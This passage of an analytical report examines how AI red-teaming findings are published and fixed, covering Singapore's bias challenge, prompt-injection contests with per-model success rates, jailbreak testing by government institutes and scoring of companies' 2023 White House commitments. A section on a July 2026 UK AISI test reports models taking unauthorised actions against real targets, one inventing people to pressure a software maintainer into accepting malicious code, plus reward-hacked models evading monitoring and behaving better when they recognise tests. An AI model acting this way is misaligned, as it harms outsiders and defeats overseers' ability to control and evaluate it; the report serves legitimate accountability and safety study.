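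The Decoder names none of these people and mentions no order to suppress the report. Officials may have decided without being told to that it was a bad time to publish. The report also criticised NIST's own risk framework, which gave them a more ordinary reason to be reluctant. Without a statement from the agency, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was political or just bureaucratic caution, and no official has had to defend it.

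The organisers were still discreet in 2025, when Kennedy and colleagues presented a paper at the next CAMLIS conference on the ARIA pilot, the 2024 CAMLIS exercise and the Singapore challenge. They attributed the CAMLIS exercise to Humane Intelligence and "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", but thanked "our colleagues at NIST" at the end. NIST's involvement was already public, because the blogger had written in *Red Teaming*, during the online phase, that the NIST-ARIA exercise would lead to an event at CAMLIS. The paper describes the results of that event as "scientifically significant" but does not list them or mention the number 139.

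The public thus learned more company names from press coverage of the findings NIST withheld than from the scores NIST published. But readers of the coverage don't know how many of the 139 flaws testers found in each system, how serious the flaws were, or whether testers counted two similar tricks as one flaw or two. A company that wanted to dispute its share of the flaws would have no official document to respond to.

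### What Singapore released, and what it built

Singapore's media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), worked with Humane Intelligence at almost the same time. In January 2025, Singapore's AI safety institute promised a report for the following month (Singapore AISI, *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2025). IMDA published it on 11 February, less than eight weeks after the last tests. A newspaper story carried by Magzter said the report was meant to urge developers to fix their models.

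The challenge tested for cultural stereotypes in nine Asian countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 specialists in subjects such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore in November, and 308 people took part online in December. Before the event, the specialists listed the three kinds of bias that mattered most in each country. Annotators followed a written guide to what counted as harmful. These preparations addressed the kind of disagreement that had troubled the graders at DEF CON.

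Participants behaved like ordinary users and did not use elaborate tricks. At the in-person event, annotators accepted 1,335 of 2,209 submissions as successful, and 86.1% of those needed only one question. Asking which South Korean province had the prettiest people could bring out a stereotype. Gender bias was the most common kind, at 26.1% of successes.

Tests in regional languages produced 69.4% of the successes and tests in English 30.6%. IMDA took this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but cautioned that the participants' language skills affected the figures. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), by two people from Japanese organisations involved in the challenge, records that four of the nine delegations (India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore) found it easier to get harmful answers in English. The gap must therefore vary between countries, and a developer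 would need the figures for each language before deciding what to fix.

IMDA named all four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Cohere's Aya 23-8B and SEA-LION, which comes from the government-backed programme AI Singapore. It deserves credit for including a local model whose results might have embarrassed the government. However, the report's executive summary breaks the results down by language and type of bias but not by model, so it does not help readers choose between the models or question a particular developer.

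It is even unclear which model versions were tested. The University of Tokyo account lists a different version of Llama and a different Aya model from IMDA's list, as well as a "Claude 3.4". IMDA's list is more reliable, since the testers saw only code names, which may explain the confusion. But anyone who wants to check whether a failure has been fixed needs to know exactly which model failed.

Singapore's IMDA built on the findings by releasing its method for others to use and announcing that it would turn the data into benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that developers can run repeatedly. India's national AI programme planned a similar exercise covering more of the country's languages. Singapore's institute said that such work supported the joint testing of models by government bodies from several countries in the international network of AI safety institutes. Singapore and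 Japan produced a joint report on tests in ten linguistic environments, which the minister Josephine Teo presented at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to the testing company Resaro. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* explains that the aim was to find gaps in safeguards that developers had built and tested mainly in English.

In a second Singapore challenge, in January 2026, more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from AI applications. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that one participant needed more than an hour to make an application leak its secret in English, while the same application leaked it immediately in Khmer. IMDA published these early observations and promised a full report later in the year.

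The organisers had built simulated applications, so there was no commercial product to name. This made the experiment cleaner and avoided awkward negotiations with companies. But however well IMDA publishes the findings, they are lessons for the industry in general, and no particular company has to explain a fault.

### Failure rates with names attached

The most detailed results for individual models came from contests on a platform owned by the AI-security company Gray Swan. The contests tested AI agents, which can act for a user, for example by sending emails, changing code or buying things. The main danger is that an agent will follow instructions an attacker has hidden in something it reads.

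The British institute, UK AISI, sponsored a contest in March and April 2025 alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The American institute joined as a judge near the end, as Gray Swan (2025) announced on 2 April. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by staff of Gray Swan and UK AISI, names each model and charts how often attacks on it succeeded. Participants made every model break every kind of rule at least once, but Anthropic's Claude models resisted best.

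The American institute had become CAISI by the next large contest, in late 2025. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, also gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

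These rates are easier to interpret than the DEF CON figures because the denominator is every attempt against that model, including those the player never submitted for judging. The organisers gave each participant a different set of code names, and most models faced a similar number of attackers. Attackers had an easier task than they would in real life, since they could see the agent's earlier conversation. The rates therefore do not predict how often agents fail in ordinary use, as stated in the paper. But they give customers a reasonable guide to which agents resist this sort of attack better.

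Naming the models also let outsiders follow a company's progress. The researchers took 2,679 successful attacks and tried them again on all the models, adding the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks worked 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. Outsiders can see that the newer model did better on the same attacks, though not what Google changed or why. They couldn't make this comparison with the DEF CON data, which was anonymous.

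The organisers published only part of the material. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. CAISI and UK AISI received the full dataset. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on one open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen, but on none of the closed commercial ones. This division is sensible because most of the withheld material would help attackers, and the public doesn't need it to see how each model performed.

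As at DEF CON, some of the people reporting the results worked for companies whose models were tested. The authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and both government institutes, but nobody from Google, whose model came last. The random code names and largely automatic judging make favouritism unlikely, but a reader might reasonably want CAISI or UK AISI to check the figures independently, and both have the data to do so.

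CAISI's own account of the contest, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, discloses less. It gives the totals and reports that models "differed sharply", but does not identify which did well or badly. The one developer it names is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models it describes, citing a separate evaluation, as more vulnerable to this type of attack than leading American models.

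### Politics or dependence?

Governments may withhold information because politicians control what an agency can say, or because the agency needs the goodwill of the companies it tests. The four cases suggest that political control better explains the missing CAMLIS report, while the need for goodwill better explains the missing names.

Direct testimony supports the political explanation, and the timing fits. But the Trump administration did not stop all such work. The American institute joined Gray Swan's contest as a judge within three months of the inauguration, and NIST published the ARIA pilot in November 2025. The Decoder points out that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 even called for the kind of testing done at CAMLIS.

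If politics was the reason, the problem was probably the subject or the timing. The Action Plan also told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. The CAMLIS testers had used that framework as their guide, and disinformation was among the risks. The ARIA pilot dealt with television plots and hot dogs, and the Gray Swan contests with computer security. Singapore's government, which had no such objection, published a whole report on bias. The pattern is consistent but rests on only four cases, and the former employee's remark about the Biden years suggests that some of the reluctance began earlier.

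Dependence on companies explains the CAMLIS decision less well. The four owners had volunteered their systems and sent staff to watch, and nobody is reported as saying that the owners objected to publication. Singapore also relied on companies' cooperation and published within weeks.

The promise to identify participants in NIST's ARIA tests disappeared from the public rules in August 2024, when Biden was still president and registration was opening. An agency that tests only the systems owners submit has an obvious reason to offer them discretion. Developers get the same bargain in other voluntary tests. Under its agreements for private testing before release, the US AI Safety Institute planned to send its suggestions for improvement to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NIST. Participants in a voluntary evaluation programme that NIST launched in 2026 receive detailed results and comparisons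 with their competitors, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

Yet agencies may overestimate how much confidentiality companies require. Google's model was named in the results of the late-2025 contest, where it came last. Gray Swan repeated the contest five times between early 2026 and August, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, still lists Google DeepMind as a partner, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and both government institutes. The bad public result evidently did not end the relationship. Companies may tolerate a poor score more readily when all their main rivals appear in the same table because, as in Grossman and Milgrom's theory, withdrawing would draw attention to them.

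CAISI's decision to name DeepSeek fits both explanations. An American agency has political reasons to point out the weaknesses of a Chinese rival. CAISI also doesn't need DeepSeek's goodwill, because it can download the company's open-weight models and test them without permission. Publishing a poor result for an American company that CAISI relies on would be more revealing. CAISI staff co-wrote the joint paper, which publicly reports one such result, Gemini's 8.5%, but the agency left it out of the summary on its own website.

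## Did companies fix the flaws that testers reported?

Customers can learn from a published score that a model failed, but not whether the company did anything about it. There is less evidence of repairs than of flaws, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. That evidence is also hard to interpret, because repairing a language model is very different from repairing ordinary software.

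### Why a model is harder to repair

When a researcher finds a security hole in an ordinary program, an engineer can usually rewrite the faulty code and send everyone the new version. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, so there is no faulty line to rewrite. The same question can also get a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on the next.

A single bad answer may therefore be a rare slip or a sign of a systematic problem. McGregor and colleagues give the example of two lawyers who submitted court briefs citing cases that a chatbot had invented, although nobody had attacked the chatbots. Without measuring how often chatbots invent cases, one can't tell whether these were occasional errors that everyone should expect or evidence of a deeper problem that the developer ought to investigate and disclose.

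Rare flaws are also much harder to confirm as fixed than common ones. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100 conversations about some subject. The developer changes something, and a tester then holds 20 conversations without getting a bad answer. If the change had done nothing, the tester would still have had an 82% chance of that result. It would take about 300 conversations without a bad answer to bring that chance down to 5%. For a flaw that appears half the time, ten conversations are plenty, since an unfixed chatbot would pass all ten only about once in a thousand tries. A rare failure can still harm many people if millions use the product.

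Developers also have to decide where to make the repair. They usually adjust a filter, but the model can still produce the bad answer whenever the filter misses it. A stricter filter will also refuse more innocent requests. McGregor and colleagues found that whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted it, which no filter can detect. Some flaws also come from how the parts of a system are connected. In the system they tested, the organisers had connected the filter to the model more permissively than the developers expected. This made the system easier to misuse, and retraining the model would not have been the obvious remedy.

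Outside testers seldom see these decisions. Singh and colleagues interviewed the hired tester who wasn't told about the team's prompts. They attribute part of the problem to how late the public gets involved. Public events invite people to judge systems that companies have already built, and give them no direct part in shaping those still in development. People who find a flaw are not present when the company later decides what to do about it. The study can't show how many testers hear back, but those who hear nothing can't tell whether the company fixed the flaw or ignored it.

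### Two hundred reports on one model

The second public test at DEF CON, in August 2024, was partly an attempt to collect more than single bad answers. The organisers asked participants for *flaw reports*, an idea that Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee had proposed earlier that year in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope, so a developer has to say what the model is for before anyone can show that it has a flaw.

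The Allen Institute for AI supplied its open model, OLMo, with a filter called WildGuard. The model card, a document describing a model's intended use and performance, contained deliberately unachievable claims, and the organisers challenged hackers to disprove them. A successful report had to concern something important, include supporting evidence and show that the model's behaviour contradicted the card. UK AISI contributed the data format and example code.

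Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money. Reviewers sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the report showed a single instance of a familiar kind of failure. Participants could revise and resubmit.

McGregor and colleagues don't say how many reports the reviewers accepted, but the payments set rough limits. Successful reports earned either $50 or $500. The most successful participant, a security engineer, won $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus and two $500 awards, so the other $350 came from seven $50 awards. The remaining $5,050 in payments could have covered as few as 11 awards to other people or as many as 101. If there were no other bonuses, between 20 and 110 of the 200 reports earned money. Across most of that range, a large majority of reports would have failed.

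The reviewers improvised the $50 award. At first they refused to pay for single examples, which frustrated hackers used to being paid for them. They introduced the award to keep people interested, but received so many examples of users tricking the model past its safeguards that they stopped paying $50 for that category at the end of the first day. The engineer complained about both decisions but later showed that the filter failed systematically. Judging by this case, people can learn to write useful reports within a weekend if someone explains what is missing. That takes a lot of staff, and a company that receives reports only through a web form will probably get worse ones.

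The clearest fix followed a report from a participant with a background in policy research, who showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The model card had promised support for all common uses, which seemed to include legal advice. The developers changed the card to exclude it. McGregor and colleagues argue that the change makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistake.

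This seems optimistic, because a warning fixes a flaw only to the extent that people heed it. The model kept giving legal advice exactly as before, and a lawyer who doesn't check a chatbot's citations is unlikely to have read its model card. The warning does help businesses choosing a model for a legal product, since they have more reason to read the documentation, and it leaves them less excuse if something goes wrong.

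McGregor and colleagues say that the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard will benefit from the reports of tricks that got past the filter, but they give no results from before and after a repair. The event otherwise left a far better record than its 2023 predecessor. It named the model, the developers published every change to the model card, and the software logged each prompt and answer, so participants could not make the model look worse by reporting only its failures.

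The developers and their partners at UL Research Institutes, a safety-testing organisation, decided which reports to accept, although Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee had recommended an independent panel. Volunteers argued the participants' side, and the Allen Institute had little to gain from rejecting good reports, since it had invited people to find the model's weaknesses. A company protecting its commercial reputation would have more to gain from rejecting them, particularly if it could classify an embarrassing failure as a known limitation.

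### Repairs after government tests

The strongest evidence that companies fixed reported flaws comes from two accounts published on 12 September 2025: OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Both describe private, voluntary testing by the two government institutes.

| Testers and product | Flaws reported | Response, according to the company | Stated repair time |
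|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | Two | Fixed | One business day |
| UK AISI, on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | More than a dozen detailed reports | Changes to the product, to the enforcement of rules and to the training of filters | None |
| CAISI and UK AISI, on Anthropic's filters | "A range", with five examples | Patches, better detection and one redesign; work on one example continued | None |

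ChatGPT Agent can use websites on a person's behalf. The two flaws CAISI found could, in certain circumstances, have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other sites. CAISI at first believed that other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit, but its staff then found an attack that worked about half the time. If they had stopped at the first conclusion, OpenAI would have had much less reason to fix the flaws quickly.

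The one-business-day fix is a poor guide to how quickly companies can repair models. OpenAI describes the two flaws as traditional software vulnerabilities, which the attack combined with a way of hijacking the AI agent. Engineers can fix such vulnerabilities in a day, which stops this particular attack but may leave the agent as easy to hijack as before. A few months later, attackers in the Gray Swan contest could still, at least occasionally, hijack all 13 models they faced.

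The work on biological misuse better represents the difficulties with language models. UK AISI began in May 2025 and met OpenAI's technical staff about once a week until August. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. After each round, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and the institute attacked them again. Public events lack this retesting, which lets testers find out whether a fix works.

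OpenAI gave UK AISI access to unreleased safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the software that monitors conversations. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Some of the flaws that UK AISI found would therefore have been much harder for a real attacker to find. OpenAI says that some reports led to fixes, but it doesn't say whether all of them did or how many remained open.

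Anthropic reports that after the government testers found one universal jailbreak, it redesigned its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than only block that example. For other flaws, it made patches or improved its filters. The testers had recently built a system that refined attacks automatically, and Anthropic was still using the results to improve its safeguards when it published its account. Admitting that this work was unfinished perhaps makes its claims about the other repairs a little more believable.

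Government statements about these fixes direct readers back to the companies' own accounts. UK AISI announced that the companies had described how the institutes helped them find and fix flaws, and referred readers to the companies' websites. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, did much the same on 25 September, saying that the posts described "concrete security improvements" resulting from CAISI's work. OpenAI is the only source for the repair time, and it paraphrases UK AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

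The endorsements are still some evidence that the flaws were fixed, because staff at both institutes knew what they had reported and would probably have objected if a company had claimed a repair it hadn't made. But the institutes need the companies' cooperation, and a story of flaws found and fixed makes both sides look good. They could have removed most of the doubt by publishing a few figures, such as the number of reports still open and how often the original attacks worked before and after the repairs. These figures wouldn't have given attackers any useful instructions.

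Later evidence suggests that the safeguards improved but were still not secure. OpenAI says that, by the end of the intensive testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account first. UK AISI could evidently still find one, and in February 2026 it announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The earlier repairs can still count as progress, because a safeguard that takes hours to break is better than one that takes minutes. A company can reasonably say that it made misuse harder, but a customer who hears that it "fixed the vulnerabilities" may think the protection is more permanent than it is.

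### An incident during a government test

In July 2026 a UK AISI test exposed a flaw in a model and a flaw in the test. The institute was measuring the hacking ability of seven models by asking them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left the models connected to the real internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped the tests within about an hour.

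According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a publicly used software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm but wrote that in several cases this had depended on human vigilance.

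UK AISI published the report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. The institute named both models, counted their actions and described its own mistakes. It had not reconsidered its policy on internet access quickly enough as models improved, had no monitoring designed to stop a run in progress, and had set up some runs so badly that the model wrongly believed it had no legitimate way to finish the task. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* called the 35-page technical report "admirably thorough". It also asked why the institute had run such a test without better controls four days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

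The institute presumably found it easier to be open because outsiders were affected. It had to notify GitHub, where the worst case took place, and the people whom the models had contacted, so it couldn't easily have kept the incident quiet. Even so, the institute's report does better on publication and attribution than any of the American government's releases about its tests.

UK AISI then tightened its control of internet access, began to introduce live monitoring and added checks that each task was solvable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) covers this incident and others in which Claude models had reached real systems during tests. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and built software that detects and blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased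 models with reduced safeguards to commit to practices including no internet access by default and a monitor that can end the test.

Those rules are sensible, and UK AISI had reached similar conclusions about its own methods. But with these rules a company sets conditions for the people who examine its products, whereas inspectors usually set conditions for the company. In a voluntary system, testers have to accept the company's conditions, reasonable or not, or lose access.

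Better containment protects outsiders from a badly behaved model but doesn't make the model behave better. Anthropic suspected that the bad behavior came partly from training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model attacked systems and tried to get around monitoring more than Anthropic's released models did. Anthropic had spent about a month in the spring overhauling its training tasks and had flagged more than 10% of them for problems. The overhaul came before the July incident, so it wasn't a response to it, and it evidently didn't solve the whole problem.

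UK AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the original test in simulations, so that the model could not reach anyone real. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

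In these replays, Mythos 5's answers to the researchers suggest that it often could recognise that it might hurt real people. Clearer instructions might have been enough if it had failed to realise this, but on their own they may not stop the attacks.

Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Claude Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. UK AISI's replays also showed newer Claude models attacking less, but these models more often said that they were being tested. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

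If training caused the fall from 80% to 30%, the flaw has been partly fixed. If the newer models behave well because they recognise a test, the simulations would overstate how much the flaw has been fixed in ordinary use. Both explanations could be partly true. Ordinary software patches don't raise this problem, because a program doesn't change its behaviour when it is being tested.

OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did worse than its predecessors. Before its public release, UK AISI ran it through fully simulated hacking tests with its filters off. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it attacked outside targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) gives the rate in its title. That rate should not be compared with Anthropic's 30%,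 because the two organisations used different simulations. The comparison with OpenAI's earlier models is more informative, and the public can make it because a government tester tested again for a known problem and published the result under the model's name.

The institute could do so only because OpenAI gave it the model. According to an eWeek headline, Anthropic kept a later Claude model out of the institute's pre-release testing. Whatever the reason, a tester that needs permission may be unable to check a fix before the model's public release, when the result would be most useful.

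### Medical devices and voting machines

DEF CON had hosted tests of other technologies for years before it tested chatbots, and two of those tests had very different outcomes. In the medical-device lab, hackers report flaws directly to manufacturers, who bring equipment such as infusion pumps and patient monitors, and often the engineers who understand it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has openly supported the lab and in 2019 urged manufacturers to take part.

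The Voting Village began in 2017 with election equipment that its organisers had mostly bought second-hand. Hackers found a way into every machine that first weekend. The organisers published reports naming the makers and models, so the Village did better on publication and attribution than the device lab, where much of what hackers find stays private until a repair is ready. But reporting a flaw did not ensure its repair. The Village's 2018 report described a vote-counting machine that still had a serious flaw about ten years after researchers had disclosed it to the manufacturer. Election Systems & Software, the largest American maker of voting machines, did not announce a formal policy for receiving reports from outside researchers until 2020.

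The companies' attitudes to hackers explain some of the difference. Publicity can't explain it, since the voting-machine companies had more of it. Device makers chose to take part, and those that expected to ignore the findings had little reason to come, so the lab would have had a better record even if it had changed nobody's behaviour. Most voting-machine makers did not choose to take part. They complained that the tests were unrealistic, because hackers at a convention can take a machine apart without a poll worker stopping them. This was a fair point about how easily someone could steal an election, but it didn't justify leaving a known flaw in place for a decade.

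The difficulty of making repairs probably mattered more. Under FDA guidance, a medical device manufacturer usually doesn't need the agency's approval before releasing a change that only strengthens security. Changes to certified voting software generally have to go through further testing and approval. Local election offices with small budgets then have to install them on machines they may have owned for fifteen years. A voting machine manufacturer could therefore take years to repair a flaw even if it sincerely wanted to.

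Unlike the hackers at the lab, the FDA had power over the companies, and it also gave them a reason to be quick. Its 2016 guidance on devices already in use offered manufacturers relief from a formal reporting requirement for a serious vulnerability if they told customers within 30 days, fixed it within 60, and belonged to a group for sharing such information, and if nobody had been seriously harmed. A December 2022 law required makers of new internet-capable devices to submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities, including those that outsiders report.

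The Voting Village had one quick success, which fits the same explanation. In September 2017, a few weeks after the first event, Virginia's elections board withdrew approval from the state's remaining paperless touchscreen machines. The manufacturers had not repaired them. The board read the evidence and used its authority to remove the machines.

In the government institutes' private AI tests, as in the medical-device lab, developers take part willingly, their engineers talk to the testers, and both sides keep the details private while flaws are being fixed. This may be why these tests have produced the best evidence of repair. The 2023 DEF CON test lacked both the lab's direct contact between testers and engineers and the Village's public naming of manufacturers.

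Researchers have tried to design such a route for AI flaws in general. Besides an independent panel, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed fuller model cards and a way to verify reports automatically. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, called for standard report forms and legal protection for researchers who test in good faith. It also proposed a system for passing reports to every company affected, because a trick that works on one model often works on others. With these reforms, outsiders would know where to report a flaw and could do so without fear of a lawsuit, but the company would still decide whether and when to fix it.

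## Did companies keep the promises they made to the White House in 2023?

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would reward outsiders who reported weaknesses in their AI systems. This was one of eight voluntary commitments, which President Biden called "real" and "concrete", according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*.

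### What the companies signed

The companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, using both staff and outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and leaks;
4. offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses;
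5. develop watermarks or other ways to tell whether AI produced a sound or an image;
6. report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and on suitable and unsuitable uses;
7. research the risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. use AI to help with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments first. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

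The promises about particular models were narrower than they sounded. In July they covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4, so these promises required nothing of a company that never surpassed GPT-4. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. It still didn't cover a smaller and cheaper model, even if millions of people used it.

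Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept their promises. O'Brien and Miller noted in their news report on the first signing that some promises called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The administration promised to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". Only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep or break the other seven without telling the public. The White House could have served as a forum in Bovens's sense, but the companies had no duty to explain themselves to it afterwards.

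### How four researchers scored sixteen companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive attempt to find out what the companies had done. It turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, based on their wording. The red-teaming promise became three questions: whether the company had tested its models internally, whether it had used outside testers, and whether the tests had covered all the listed risks. Scoring 16 companies on all 30 questions produced 480 scores.

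The researchers then looked through what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and usage policies, for evidence. They used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find documents they had missed. They ignored news reports, leaks and outside analyses. This seemed fairer because every company could control its score by deciding what to publish, but it also meant that a scandal could not lower a company's score.

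Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question, giving 1 if the documents showed that the company had done what it promised and 0 otherwise. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion.

Two people awarding points at random, at the same overall rate as in the final scores, would have agreed about half the time, so the scorers' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. They name the promises' vague wording as a main cause of their disagreements. It is hard to decide, for example, whether a software company has done enough to "protect children". The scorers published their reasons for each score, so anyone can dispute them. Since each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, a small gap between two companies means very little.

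### The results

OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3%. (Other versions of the paper and its abstract give averages from 52% to 54%, which makes no practical difference.)

Counting up the published scores gives these totals for each promise:

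| Promise | Questions | Points awarded | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35.4% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 34 of 64 | 53.1% |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 8 or 11 of 48 | 16.7% or 22.9% |
| Rewards for outside reports | 2 | 11 of 32 | 34.4% |
| Watermarking | 4 | 59 of 64 | 92.2% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 72 of 112 | 64.3% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 35 of 64 | 54.7% |
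| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35.4% |

The seven companies that signed in July averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so the July group's extra time probably explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the July group's businesses better. Inflection's result supports this explanation, because it signed in July but scored 36.7%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI in the September group. The other six July signatories took the top six places. All six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that develop the most advanced models, and they presumably also had more staff to test models and write about the tests.

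The red-teaming promise is the closest to the public tests, and only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had covered every risk it listed. Transformer had reported in 2024 that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the promise specifically mentioned. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which might be an early step towards self-replication.

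Companies were much more likely to join a forum than to share information with the government. All 16 earned the point for belonging to a forum because they had joined a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute. But the researchers found no evidence that members gave the government any non-public information through it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements that let the institute test their models.

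The low score for rewarding outside reports is harder to excuse. Half of the companies scored zero. A company might have good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its model weights, but a bounty programme only attracts reports if people know about it. If researchers looking for a programme cannot find one, it probably doesn't exist or doesn't work.

The high score for watermarking is inflated because half of the companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, and the researchers gave each of them all four points by default. The other eight averaged about 84%, still the best result for any promise. Six of them got full marks, Stability AI got three points out of four, and Apple got none. If Apple had made no image or audio models, its total would have doubled from four points to eight.

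### Seventeen per cent or twenty-three?

The conference version of the paper gives two different averages for model-weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the main text. According to the main text, eleven companies scored 0, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 66.7%.

These scores can't produce an average of 22.9%. With three questions, a company can score only 0, 33.3%, 66.7% or 100%. The remaining two companies, Amazon and Google, scored more than 0 but less than the leaders, so they must have scored 33.3% each. Three scores of 66.7% and two of 33.3% add up to 266.7%, an average of 16.7% across the 16 companies. Even if Amazon and Google had matched the leaders, the average would have been only 20.8%.

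The higher figure comes from the detailed tables. There, the researchers gave Palantir, a data-analysis software company, all three points by default because they did not believe it developed frontier models. Those points raise the total from 8 to 11 out of 48, or 22.9%, and the September group's average from 43.3% to 44.6%. The main text, however, still lists Palantir among the eleven companies with 0.

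Neither treatment measures Palantir's security. Without Palantir, the companies earned 8 of a possible 45 points, or 17.8%, so they did badly however Palantir is counted. Default points have a larger effect on the study as a whole. Together with the empty points for watermarking, they make up 35 of the 256 points that the companies earned. Without those questions, the average for all eight promises falls from 53.3% to just under 50%.

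### What a point is worth

A company that scored 0 may still have kept its promise, because the score means only that the researchers found no public evidence that it did. Meta may guard its unreleased models carefully and see no benefit in describing its security measures. Still, for each of the three questions about model weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point. Wang and colleagues reasonably infer that the others could have disclosed something without helping thieves.

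A score of 1 can also mislead, because it doesn't measure quality. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its messaging services prevents it from detecting some sexual exploitation of children. The researchers decided to credit a company for any constructive step, even if other things it did worked against that step. But they gave Salesforce no credit for a bounty programme that did not specify whether it covered AI, and they gave Microsoft none for a film series about AI because it was a one-off.

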